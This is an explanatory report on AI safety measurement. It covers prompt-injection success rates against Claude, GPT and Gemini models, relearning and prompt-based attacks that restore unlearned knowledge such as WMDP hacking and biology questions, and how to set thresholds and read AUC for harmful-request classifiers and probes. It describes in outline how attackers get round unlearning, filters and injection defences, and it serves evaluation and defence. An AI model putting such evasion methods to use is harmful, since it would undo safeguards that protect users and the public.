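The substitute model, Opus 4.8, accounts for most of it. Under the old attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests meant for Fable 5.1, and attacks succeeded on 9.77% of those. Under the new attacker, it answered about 64%, which implies that attacks succeeded on almost nine in ten of those. No attack succeeded on the requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, which numbered 369 under the old attacker and 2,826 under the new one. Attacks on Opus 5 sometimes succeeded without any substitution.

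The classifier diverted the requests that looked most like hacking away from Fable 5.1, and these may have included the most effective attacks. The results therefore don't show that Fable 5.1 alone is almost immune. Finding out how it would have handled those requests would require running the test again with the classifier switched off.

Substitution did no measurable harm on the Gray Swan benchmark. When the substitute answered, 1 of 1,653 attacks succeeded, compared with 4 of 5,471 when Fable 5.1 answered. The difference from the Shade results may arise because Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models, and the substitute, an older model, is closer to those than Fable 5.1 is. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

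Adding probes can also change which model looks safer. Under the new attacker, Sonnet 5 is 37 points safer than Fable 5.1 without probes and 3 points less safe with them. The scenario count with probes still favours Sonnet 5, with 35 scenarios broken against 36 for Fable 5.1. But this count barely separates the models, because the new attacker breaks at least 35 of the 40 scenarios on every model in the table. Scenario counts are better for comparing models against a weak attacker, when attempt-level rates are all near zero, while attempt-level rates are better against a strong one.

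Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection test, but also reports that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 in November.

### Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI and Google

Customers have less data for comparing companies. VentureBeat's review of developers' disclosures noted that OpenAI's system card had no figures on how attack success grows with persistence. The review instead cited an outside test of GPT-5.2 by the firm Promptfoo, in which the success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the attack ran over several turns. However, that test measured jailbreaks, so its figures can't be compared with Anthropic's prompt-injection results.

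In the July results on the Gray Swan benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT 5.6 Sol, the most capable version of OpenAI's model. Against two other versions, Terra and Luna, the attacker succeeded 30.4% and 43.9% of the time. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5, so Opus 5's curve lies below Sol's at every budget from 1 to 15 attempts on this benchmark.

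On the enlarged benchmark, the best model from another company was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2% after 15 attempts, compared with 1.0% for Fable 5.1. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their specific protections against prompt injection, but tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include such protections. If this difference matters, it would tend to make Claude look worse.

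The July card reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios with auto mode on, and The Decoder based its headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, on that result. By the usual 95% limit, zero out of 129 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios, so it does not show that anyone has solved prompt injection. In the later 110-scenario version, Anthropic says, testers developed the attacks against the older Opus 4.7 and reused them on newer models. One attack still got through auto mode on Fable 5, after the system had handed the request to Opus 4.8.

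## Unlearned knowledge and how fast retraining restores it

The attackers in the earlier cases changed the text or images given to a model. When a developer publishes a model's weights, an attacker can also change the model itself by training it further. This threatens machine unlearning, a group of methods for removing particular knowledge from a trained model. The knowledge might be private records that someone has asked a company to delete, copyrighted books, or facts that would help someone make a biological weapon.

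The forget set is the data researchers want to remove from a model, and the retain set is the data the model should still know. After unlearning, the model should ideally behave as if it had never seen the forget set. Developers can achieve this by training a new model on the retain set alone, but that costs too much for large models. Unlearning methods instead adjust the existing weights, and they often hide knowledge without erasing it. A little further training can then restore that knowledge, a process researchers call relearning.

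To find out why retraining can restore unlearned answers, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, estimated how much each neuron in a language model raised or lowered the probability of the forgotten answer, before and after unlearning. Most of the methods they examined mainly strengthened neurons that lowered this probability and did little to weaken those that raised it. Later training that disrupts the strengthened neurons can therefore bring the answer back.

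### The relearning curve

A relearning curve plots a model's accuracy on the unlearned knowledge against the amount of further training. It is a safety curve in which the amount of training measures the attacker's effort and each correct answer counts as a failure. Researchers usually summarise it in one of four ways.

The simplest summary is the starting point, the accuracy before any retraining, but this is often the same for different methods. Yang and colleagues applied seven unlearning methods to a small version of Llama 3.2, and all seven reduced accuracy on the forget set to 0%. After retraining on a tenth of the forget set, accuracy on other forgotten questions ranged from 15% to 68%, depending on the method.

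The right target for accuracy on unlearned data is sometimes above zero. In *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, Tran and Woo (2026) made an image classifier unlearn a random 30% of its training images. A classifier trained from scratch without those images labelled 47% of them correctly, because it had learned the categories from other pictures. An unlearned classifier that scored far below 47% would also have lost some of what it learned from the other pictures.

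Another summary is the accuracy after a fixed amount of retraining, and researchers choose very different amounts. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a shared set of tools for testing unlearning, retrains for one pass through 400 examples, which is about 13 steps in batches of 32. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) retrains for 1,000 steps.

A worst-case score is the highest accuracy the attacker reaches, either at any point in the training run or across several attack settings. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, retrain for up to 100 passes through the data, average the accuracy over windows of ten passes, and report the highest average. They use the maximum because accuracy can fall if the attacker trains for too long. An attacker who stopped at the best moment would do as well as the maximum suggests, but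 finding that moment requires some correct answers to check the model against.

The fourth summary adds up the remaining error over the whole of training. Tran and Woo's convergence delay is a score of this kind.

The choice of test items also affects what the curve measures. Tran and Woo retrain on the forget set and measure accuracy on the same images. Any model improves with this retraining, including one that never saw the images before, so the result means little without a model trained from scratch for comparison. Xiao and colleagues retrain on 80% of the forget set and test on the other 20%, selected so that it shares as little information as possible with the rest. If accuracy on that 20% rises sharply, most of the knowledge must have been in the weights already.

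The choice of accuracy measure also affects how fast recovery appears. Dorna and colleagues divided the gain of a model that had never seen the forget set by the gain of unlearned models under the same retraining, capping the ratio at 1. A ratio of 1 means that the unlearned models learned no faster than the model that had never seen the data. The average was 0.98 when they measured the probability of a reworded correct answer, which suggests ordinary learning. It was 0.43 when they compared that probability with the probability of a similar wrong answer, which suggests fast recovery. The two averages cover somewhat different models, because they tested each measure only on models that seemed to have forgotten according to that measure.

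### Relearning convergence delay

Let $E(t)$ be the model's error on the forget set after an amount $t$ of retraining, and $E_{\text{best}}$ the error of a model fully trained on that set. Tran and Woo define the relearning convergence delay as

$$\text{RCD}=\int_0^{\infty}\left[E(t)-E_{\text{best}}\right]dt.$$

A higher delay is safer. Retraining can't continue indefinitely, so the image-classification tests stop after 100 epochs (passes through the data) and measure the delay by adding up the share of forget-set images that the model still gets wrong after each epoch.

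In one test, a model trained from scratch without the forget set had a delay of 44.91. Unlearning by assigning random labels to the forget set gave 30.82. SCRUB, which pushes the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original ones, gave 8.37. Continuing to train on the retain set gave 4.32. Dividing each delay by 100 gives the attacker's average error over the run, so its average accuracy was about 55% against the model trained from scratch, 69% against random labels, 92% against SCRUB and 96% against continued training.

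The delay is therefore an inverted area score on a linear epoch axis, so late epochs count as much as early ones. If a model relearns almost everything in the first few epochs, most of the sum comes from later epochs, after the unlearning has been almost entirely undone.

Tran and Woo also prove an upper limit on the delay when the attacker uses gradient descent, the basic training method in which each step moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Suppose the loss is convex, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl, with greatest curvature $\lambda_1$ and least curvature $\lambda_d$ at the start of retraining. With a suitable step size, each step removes at least a fraction $\lambda_d/\lambda_1$ of the remaining excess loss. The excess then shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-t\lambda_d/\lambda_1}$, and the area under that exponential gives

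$$\text{RCD}\le\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_d}\left(L_0-L_{\text{best}}\right),$$

where $L_0$ is the loss before retraining. Real neural networks don't have convex losses, so the limit is only a guide. It does show that the delay combines two things, how much the model seems to have forgotten and how slowly it relearns.

Two different curves can therefore have the same delay. Suppose method P leaves a model with 10% accuracy and method Q leaves it with 40%. During retraining, the error falls as $0.9e^{-t/20}$ for P and $0.6e^{-t/30}$ for Q, with $t$ in epochs. Both delays are 18. After 10 epochs, the attacker has reached 45% accuracy against P and 57% against Q. The curves cross at about 24 epochs, and after 50 the attacker has reached 93% against P and 89% against Q. P is the better choice against attackers who can do only a little training.

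Tran and Woo checked whether the attacker's step size changes the ranking of real methods. They tried three sizes, each ten times smaller than the last, and found only minor changes in order. When they removed whole image categories, though, the smallest steps made the delays almost indistinguishable. With such small steps, 100 epochs are too few for differences in the methods' relearning speeds to separate the curves.

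A model damaged by unlearning can also have a long delay. SalUn, a method that changes only the weights most relevant to the forget set, had a relatively long delay after random images were removed. But in the test with 30% of images removed, its accuracy on the images it was supposed to keep was 57%, compared with 93% for the model trained from scratch. Tran and Woo therefore plot the delay against how closely each unlearned model matches the one trained from scratch.

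The clearest disagreement between summaries came from Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. Tran and Woo removed its ability to produce nude images, then measured how often it still produced them and how slowly it relearned (the delay). With ESD, an existing method for erasing concepts, 41% of test images showed nudity. Adding random noise to the weights during unlearning cut this to 22% but also shortened the delay from 538 to 524. For SalUn, adding noise and a step that worsens performance on the forget set cut nudity from 50% to 25% and shortened the delay from 530 to 507. In both cases, the modified method looks safer than the original when judged by nudity before retraining, but less safe when judged by the delay.

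The differences in delay are only 3% and 5%, and Tran and Woo conclude that all the methods are about equally vulnerable to retraining. The nudity rates are therefore a better basis for choosing among them. Tran and Woo designed their additions to slow down an attacker who uses plain gradient descent, but they retrained Stable Diffusion with Adam, a popular optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight. An attacker will use whichever optimiser works best, so a cautious tester would report the shortest delay across several optimisers.

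### Why the amount recovered can mislead

Many papers report how much accuracy retraining restores, which is the accuracy after retraining minus the accuracy before it. This measure can favour a method that is worse both before and after retraining.

Xiao and colleagues report it for Llama 3.1 8B on three forget sets. Two contain multiple-choice questions about hacking and biology from WMDP, a benchmark of potentially dangerous knowledge, and the third contains questions about the dates of twentieth-century events. The next table shows three pairs from their results. Gradient ascent trains the model to make the forget-set text less likely. RMU pushes the model's internal activity on that text towards a random pattern, and MLP Breaking pushes it away from its original values. CIR and MCU, described below, are additions meant to make unlearning last.

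| Forget set and method | Before retraining | After retraining | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates, gradient ascent | 46.1% | 64.0% | 18.0 |
| Dates, MLP Breaking | 27.0% | 51.5% | 24.5 |
| Hacking, RMU with CIR and MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% | 11.6 |
| Hacking, MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 17.0 |
| Biology, RMU with CIR and MCU | 32.2% | 39.5% | 7.3 |
| Biology, MLP Breaking with CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 7.6 |

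In each pair, the second method leaves less knowledge both before and after retraining, yet the first has the smaller difference. The original model scored 68.4% on the dates, and guessing among four options would score about 25%. Gradient ascent had therefore removed only about half of what it could have, which left less for the attacker to restore. A method that removed nothing would look almost perfect by this measure, because its difference would be near zero.

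Unlike the summaries defined earlier, a difference between two points on a curve can favour a model that is worse at every budget, because raising the starting point improves the score.

Guessing distorts the comparison further. Random guesses on four-option questions are right 25% of the time, so a model that scores 20.2% is avoiding the correct answer. If retraining only made it guess at random, its accuracy would rise by almost 5 points without it recovering any knowledge.

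The difference can also hide improvements. On Qwen3-8B, another open model, adding MCU to MLP Breaking and CIR lowered accuracy after retraining from 40.6% to 30.9%, but the difference on the dates only fell from 1.1 to 0.8 points.

Xiao and colleagues wanted to measure how well forgetting lasts separately from how much a model forgets. They ran unlearning with and without MCU, saved a copy of the model after every epoch, and attacked each copy. They then compared copies that had nearly the same accuracy before the attack and performed similarly on ordinary text.

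| Forget set and method | Before, unmatched | After, unmatched | Before, matched | After, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, without MCU | 20.2% | 37.2% | 23.6% | 38.9% |
| Hacking, with MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 23.9% | 32.6% |
| Biology, without MCU | 22.1% | 29.7% | 23.2% | 29.6% |
| Biology, with MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 22.8% | 25.4% |

MCU ranks ahead with or without matching. On the hacking questions, matching reduced its apparent advantage from 11.3 points to 6.6 when measured as a difference. Measured by accuracy after retraining, the advantage was 5.6 points without matching and 6.3 with it, so this simpler score was already close to the matched result. On biology, the starting points were nearly equal, so matching changed little.

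These comparisons use only about 41 test questions on hacking and 29 on biology, a fifth of the full sets of 203 and 144. Xiao and colleagues reduce the noise by scoring the probability that the model gives to the correct answer instead of counting correct answers. Still, the 4-point advantage on biology is weaker evidence than the 6-point advantage on hacking.

Their explanation for why some unlearning lasts also bears on how long a test should run. A model's internal activity varies a lot in a few directions, which reflect patterns common to many texts, and only slightly in thousands of others. Xiao and colleagues found that ordinary unlearning mostly changes the few dominant directions. Using a linear approximation of training, they estimate that after $T$ steps of retraining the share of the change reversed along direction $k$ is

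$$1-e^{-c\sigma_k^2T},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance in that direction and $c$ is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as many steps to recover equally. MCU removes the dominant directions from the unlearning objective so that the forgetting happens in the slower ones, and CIR filters the weight updates for a similar purpose. If the approximation is right, a short retraining test mainly measures the dominant directions, and it could make a method look durable when its changes would come undone in a longer attack.

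### More data and other ways of tampering

Yang and colleagues removed facts about well-known people from Llama 3.2, then retrained it as an attacker might, using 10% of the forget set, 30% of it, or 1,000 harmless examples of following instructions. The table gives accuracy on forgotten questions that were not in the retraining data, for four of the seven methods. NPO treats the forgotten answers as examples of what the model should not say. SSIUU, Yang and colleagues' own method, is designed to stop neurons from merely suppressing the answer.

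| Method | 10% of forget set | 30% of forget set | Harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68% | 73% | 17% |
| RMU | 53% | 76% | 14% |
| NPO | 18% | 19% | 19% |
| SSIUU | 15% | 14% | 13% |

With 10% of the forget set, RMU looks 16 points safer than gradient ascent, but with 30% it looks 2 points less safe. On a second model, Qwen 2.5, NPO looks 4 points safer than gradient difference (gradient ascent plus ordinary training on the retain set) at 10% and 5 points less safe at 30%.

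Both reversals could easily be due to chance. The rates for gradient ascent and RMU at 10% are 68.42% and 52.63%, which match 13 and 10 correct answers out of 19. The test may therefore have covered as few as 19 questions. The test questions also change with the budget, because retraining on more of the forget set leaves fewer questions to test on.

The type of retraining makes a larger difference than the amount. RMU looks 4 points safer than NPO after harmless retraining, but NPO looks 34 and 57 points safer in the two tests that retrain on parts of the forget set. A company that lets customers adapt a model to their own work may care most about accidental recovery. A developer who publishes the weights also has to expect deliberate attacks, and for those the evidence clearly favours NPO on this model. SSIUU had the lowest accuracy of all seven methods in all three tests on both models,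 so it ranks as the safest however these results are weighted.

Xiao and colleagues also tried training the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's internal activity. This attack needs a copy of the original, so a real attacker would already have the knowledge, but it is still a useful check on a method that works by altering internal activity. Against MLP Breaking with CIR, it recovered slightly less than ordinary retraining on hacking (35.8% against 37.2%) and slightly more on biology (31.8% against 29.7%). The pattern was the same with MCU added. Adding MCU reduced recovery under both attacks, and the worst-case result fell from 37.2% to 31.6% on hacking and from 31.8% to 28.0% on biology.

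### Recovery through prompts alone

Knowledge can also come back without any change to the weights. REBEL, the system that Rybak and colleagues built, uses one language model to rewrite a question and, for open-ended questions, another to judge how much of the forgotten answer each response reveals. It starts with 1,500 rewritten prompts, keeps the 20 whose responses reveal the most, rewrites those, and repeats this for up to five rounds. It uses up to 4,220 prompts per question.

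Rybak and colleagues compared NPO with SimNPO, a simpler version that doesn't need the original model as a reference. On a sample of 100 WMDP biology questions, the two had almost the same accuracy in an ordinary test (27% and 25%) and similar relearning curves over 1,000 steps. But REBEL succeeded on 60% of questions with NPO and 33% with SimNPO. The table also includes their results on 400 questions from TOFU, a dataset about invented authors. In the rows for repeated samples, the attacker uses an attack prompt but doesn't adapt it between attempts.

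| Test | NPO | SimNPO | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, original question | 25% | 22% | SimNPO |
| WMDP, 1,000 samples | 44% | 26% | SimNPO |
| WMDP, REBEL | 60% | 33% | SimNPO |
| TOFU, original question | 4.75% | 2.00% | SimNPO |
| TOFU, 10 samples | 7.25% | 18.50% | NPO |
| TOFU, 1,000 samples | 18.75% | 45.25% | NPO |
| TOFU, REBEL | 36.25% | 60.00% | NPO |

On TOFU, SimNPO looks slightly safer than NPO when the tester asks the original question once, and much less safe under every stronger test. SimNPO did better on all three standard TOFU scores, although Rybak and colleagues describe the two methods' scores as broadly similar. The margin was wide on one of them, the average probability of the correct answer, which was 6% for SimNPO and 29% for NPO. The ranking therefore does reverse under stronger tests, and the 24-point gap under REBEL is far too large to be chance over 400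 questions.

On WMDP, ranking all six tested methods by their success rates on the original questions gives the same order as REBEL except for one neighbouring pair. The original questions understated the gaps, though, with the best and worst methods 11 points apart compared with 62 under REBEL. These results support a weaker claim than Rybak and colleagues' conclusion that resistance to adversarial prompts is "orthogonal" to the established measures. On TOFU, drawing 1,000 samples without any adaptation also gave almost the same order as REBEL, so a tester who only wants a ranking may not need the evolutionary search.

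The absolute success rates may be inflated. The model that rewrites the prompts has access to the forgotten answer, so its prompts could contain hints. On four-option questions, a model without the knowledge would also eventually pick the right option if its answer changed with the wording. Running the same prompts on a model that was never trained on the forget set would show how much of the recovery comes from these effects.

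Xuan and Li (2025) include such a control for image classifiers in *RUB*. They made classifiers forget a whole category, then searched for small pixel changes that would bring the old label back. This table shows how often the classifiers recognised the forgotten category in CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 categories.

| Method | No attack | Changes up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
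| Trained from scratch without the category | 0% | 0% |
| Continued training on the retain set | 0.5% | 99.3% |
| Random labels | 3.2% | 51.5% |

Without an attack, continued training looks nearly 3 points safer than random labels, but under attack it looks 48 points less safe. The classifier trained from scratch stayed at 0%, so the pixel changes did not force just any classifier to give the attacker's chosen label. On CIFAR-10, random labels and a method that favours zero weights tied at 0% without an attack, but under attack random labels reached 6% and the other method 98%.

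### OpenUnlearning and the choice of average

A user of an unlearned model cares about more than whether the knowledge is gone. Dorna and colleagues give each method three scores from 0 to 1 on TOFU. The first measures forgetting. The second measures privacy, by checking whether four techniques for detecting training data give the same results as on a model that never saw the forget set. The third measures how useful and fluent the model remains. They combine the three with a harmonic mean:

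$$H=\frac{3}{1/a+1/b+1/c}.$$

An arithmetic mean lets a high score make up for a low one. A harmonic mean mostly prevents this, because a single score near zero pulls the whole mean close to zero. The next table shows both means, recalculated, for five of the eight methods, with ranks among all eight in brackets. UNDIAL retrains the model on its own predictions after lowering the probability of the answers to be forgotten, and AltPO teaches the model to prefer made-up alternatives to those answers.

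| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Usefulness | Harmonic mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 (1st) | 0.65 (1st) |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 (2nd) | 0.53 (4th) |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 (3rd) | 0.51 (7th) |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 (tied 4th) | 0.55 (3rd) |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.01 (8th) | 0.59 (2nd) |

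Gradient difference moves from last place to second when the arithmetic mean replaces the harmonic mean. SimNPO stays first, and its lead over RMU grows from almost nothing to 0.12.

Gradient difference ranks last under the harmonic mean because its privacy score is only 0.003. If that score rose to 0.06, the same as AltPO's, the method's harmonic mean would rise from 0.01 to 0.16, but its arithmetic mean would rise by only 0.02. The privacy score is low because the method forgets too much. The model does so badly on the forgotten text that someone could tell which text its developer had removed. This matters a great deal if the text is a person's medical record, but hardly at all if the aim is to remove knowledge about weapons.

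Dorna and colleagues also rank the methods without privacy. Gradient difference then comes first, with a harmonic mean of 0.87, and SimNPO falls to sixth, with 0.48. Whether privacy is counted therefore has more effect on which method comes first than the choice of mean does.

One clear advantage of the harmonic mean is that it gives zero to the original model, which has forgotten nothing. The arithmetic mean gives that model 0.37, only slightly below the worst unlearning method's 0.39. But neither mean ranks the ideal result as the best possible. A model that never saw the forget set gets only 0.31 for forgetting, because it can still guess parts of the answers, and its harmonic mean is 0.58. A method that matched it on privacy and usefulness but forgot more would score higher, despite being further from the goal. Dorna and colleagues caution that different ranking schemes can give very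 different orders, and leave open which is best.

None of the three scores accounts for an attacker who adapts prompts. SimNPO ranks first under both means, but REBEL recovered more from it (60%) than from any of the other six methods that Rybak and colleagues attacked on TOFU. REBEL recovered the least (8.25%) from gradient difference, which ranks last under the harmonic mean. The comparison is rough because the two groups may have used different settings for each method. It is still a strong reason not to choose SimNPO on its combined score alone if the knowledge must stay hidden from determined users.

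## Harmful-request classifiers and the choice of threshold

A developer who runs a model on its own servers can also leave the model unchanged and put a filter in front of it. The filter is a classifier that scores how harmful each request looks and blocks those that score above a chosen threshold. Some filters are separate language models. Others are probes, which read the main model's internal activity while it processes the request. Anthropic uses probes like these against prompt injection.

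The detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of harmful requests that the filter blocks. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it blocks. Lowering the threshold raises both. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from blocking nothing to blocking everything. Higher is safer on this curve. Flipping it upside down gives a safety curve that shows the share of harmful requests the filter misses.

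### Two readings of the area under the curve

The usual summary is the area under the ROC curve (AUC, or AUROC in some papers). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. It is also the average detection rate, with every false-positive rate $p$ from 0 to 100% counting equally:

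$$\text{AUC}=\int_0^1 D(p)\,dp.$$

AUC can also be read as an area score on a linear axis of false-positive rates, which puts 90% of the weight on rates above 10%. Few operators would accept a filter that blocks one harmless request in ten.

Two invented detectors show how much this can matter.

| False-positive rate | Detector A catches | Detector B catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60% | 20% |
| 10% | 80% | 99% |

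With straight lines between these points and the two ends of the curve, the areas are

$$\text{A: }\;0.001\times0.30+0.099\times0.70+0.9\times0.90=0.880,$$

$$\text{B: }\;0.001\times0.10+0.099\times0.595+0.9\times0.995=0.955.$$

B has the higher AUC, but A catches three times as many harmful requests at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The curves cross at about 6.8%. A has the larger area under the curve up to a false-positive rate of 10%, so B's whole lead in AUC comes from rates above that.

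### When harmful requests are rare

AUC does not depend on how common harmful requests are, but the consequences of using a detector do. Suppose 100 of every million requests are harmful. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, either detector blocks about 1,000 harmless requests per million, while A catches 60 harmful ones and B catches 20. Even with A, only about 6% of the blocked requests are harmful. At a false-positive rate of 10%, B catches 99 harmful requests but blocks about 100,000 harmless ones.

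Which detector is better depends on how bad a missed harmful request is compared with a blocked harmless one. Moving from A at 0.1% to B at 10% catches 39 more harmful requests and blocks about 99,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 2,540 for each extra catch. A at 0.1% is therefore better if a miss is between about 17 and 2,540 times as bad as a false block. Below that range, having no filter is better, and above it, B at 10% is better. Someone worried about biological weapons might well put the ratio above 2,540, but a general chatbot that refused a tenth of its ordinary requests would be of little use.

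Real detectors have the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes one with an AUC of 0.879. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, it gave 12 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks. When 0.1% were attacks, only 1 alert in 250 was true. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports average false-positive rates of 1.1% to 1.4% for its detector on harmless prompts. If 1 request in 10,000 were harmful, the detector would block more than 100 harmless requests for each harmful one, even if it caught every harmful request.

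Companies that run such filters aim for much lower refusal rates. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic researchers reported that their filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 sampled conversations, or about 19 more refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) says that this refusal rate limited the filter's use in practice. The later version refused 0.05% of real traffic, or 500 requests in a million. If 100 of those million requests were harmful, at least 400 of the 500 refusals would be mistakes.

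### Hand's objection

People who compare classifiers have long known that AUC can mislead when ROC curves cross. Hand (2009) notes in *Measuring classifier performance* that crossings are likely in practice because researchers mostly compare classifiers of similar quality. He cites a 1998 study by Provost and colleagues in which one classifier dominated the others on only one of ten datasets.

Hand's main objection is more basic. Let $\pi$ be the share of requests that are harmful, and let $c$ be the cost of a missed harmful request divided by the combined cost of one miss and one false block. At threshold $t$, with detection rate $D(t)$ and false-positive rate $P(t)$, the average loss per request is

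$$c\,\pi\,[1-D(t)]+(1-c)(1-\pi)\,P(t).$$

For each value of $c$, some threshold makes this loss as small as possible. An operator who is unsure of $c$ can average the smallest loss over a range of plausible values. Hand showed that AUC is equivalent to an average of this kind. If the thresholds follow the same distribution as the scores of all the requests, the average smallest loss is

$$2\pi(1-\pi)(1-\text{AUC}),$$

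provided the ROC curve has no dents. But the scores come from the classifier. A different classifier has a different distribution of scores, which implies a different distribution of costs.

All thresholds on a straight stretch of an ROC curve are best at the same ratio of harm from a miss to harm from a false block. With 1 harmful request in 10,000, the stretch above a 10% false-positive rate gets about 90% of the weight for both detectors A and B. Thresholds there are best for A if a miss is about 45,000 times as bad as a false block, and for B if it is about 900,000 times as bad. Comparing the two AUCs therefore means judging A mostly at one ratio and B mostly at another, although the harm from a missed request doesn't depend on which detector missed it. Hand compares this to measuring two people with rulers whose units depend on their heights.

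His alternative, the H measure, averages the smallest loss over the same distribution of $c$ for every classifier. Hand recommends that researchers use their own distribution if they have a view on how bad each mistake is relative to the other, and he offers a default that peaks where the two are equally bad. That default works poorly when harmful requests are rare. In the example, more than 99% of its weight falls on ratios below 17, where the best filter blocks nothing, so both detectors would score below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. A follow-up, *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012), revises the default.

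Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, come close to what Hand asks for. They built probes for Google DeepMind that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted sum of three error rates. The weights were 50 for the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic, 5 for the share of attacks missed, and 2 for the false-positive rate on harmless questions about cybersecurity. If 1 request in 10,000 is an attack, the first two weights make one missed attack as bad as about 1,000 blocked ordinary requests, and detector A would beat B at that ratio.

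These weights had a large effect on the ranking. One probe missed no more than 9% of attacks in any of five tests but blocked 44% of very long, ordinary coding prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a classifier, missed between 11% and 34% of attacks and blocked 0.2% of the long prompts. The probe looks safer in every test if only missed attacks count, but its weighted error was 21.9%, compared with 2.2% for Gemini.

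### The reply from Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, trace the inconsistency to Hand's assumption that operators always use the best threshold. They consider this too optimistic because an operator may never have seen the ROC curve, and the best threshold on test data may not be the best on new data.

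They therefore separate the threshold from the costs. In their version, $c$ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and the operator picks a request at random and uses its score as the threshold. On the same scale as Hand's result, the expected loss is

$$\pi(1-\pi)(1-\text{AUC})+\frac{\pi^2+(1-\pi)^2}{4}.$$

The second term is the same for every classifier, so a higher AUC always means a lower expected loss. The distribution of costs is also the same for every classifier, so Hand's objection no longer applies. Flach and his co-authors add that the H measure's default distribution is at least as arbitrary as a uniform one.

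The reply shows that AUC can be a consistent measure of loss, but only for an operator who ignores the costs when setting the threshold and instead uses the score of a randomly chosen request. When harmful requests are rare, that request is almost always harmless, so the false-positive rate is about equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Half the time, this operator would block more than half of all harmless requests, and nobody runs a chatbot filter that way. Neither side disputes that AUC is a sound measure of how well a classifier ranks requests. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) later gave the more practical advice to set the threshold in whatever way suits the available information and then compare the expected losses.

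### Partial AUC and detection at a fixed false-positive rate

One way to keep an average but drop the irrelevant part of the curve is partial AUC, which Hand traces back to 1989. It stops at a chosen false-positive rate $u$. Dividing by $u$ turns it back into an average detection rate:

$$\frac{1}{u}\int_0^u D(p)\,dp.$$

For false-positive rates up to 1%, the averages are 58% for A and 22% for B. For rates up to 10%, they are 70% and 59%. B has the higher average only if the limit is above about 16%. Partial AUC suits a developer who knows the highest acceptable false-positive rate but has not chosen a threshold.

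The other option is a fixed-budget score, the detection rate at one false-positive rate. For example, Cunningham and colleagues set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and then compared how well the classifiers stopped attacks.

A threshold set to give a particular false-positive rate is only guaranteed to give that rate on the data used to set it. Two of Anthropic's systems, both set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, refused 0.073% and 0.038% of the company's own traffic. Low false-positive rates also take a lot of data to measure. In a test with 1,000 harmless prompts, the threshold for a 0.1% false-positive rate depends on the single highest-scoring prompt.

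### Detectors whose order changes

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on twelve families of published jailbreaks, with thresholds set on about 1,000 harmless prompts from real users. The table shows the results for four detectors that protect Llama 3 8B, with detection rates averaged over the twelve families. MTK compares the model's internal activity on a request with its activity on 1,600 stored examples. GradSafe compares gradients, which show how the model's weights would change in training. The linear probe takes a weighted sum of the model's internal activity. The perplexity filter looks for text to which a language model assigns low probability.

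| Detector | AUC | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 17.4% | 74.2% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 20.0% | 64.6% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 41.6% | 68.3% |
| Perplexity filter | 0.595 | 16.0% | 23.3% |

At a 1% false positive rate, the top three detectors rank in the reverse order of their AUCs. The linear probe catches more than twice as many jailbreaks as MTK, but MTK leads again at 5%. On a separate set of 500 harmless prompts, the probe blocked 0.4% at the 1% setting and MTK blocked 0.6%, so the probe's lead did not come from blocking more harmless prompts.

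The same reversal between MTK and the probe appeared on Mistral 7B, where MTK had the higher AUC (0.943 against 0.881) but the lower detection rate at 1% (16.0% against 28.6%). On Llama 2, the probe led on all three measures. The perplexity filter had an AUC of only 0.574 there, not much better than guessing, but at 1% it caught more than MTK (17.1% against 12.5%). It caught every prompt in one family of attacks, which add a strange-looking suffix to the request, but few of the fluent prompts.

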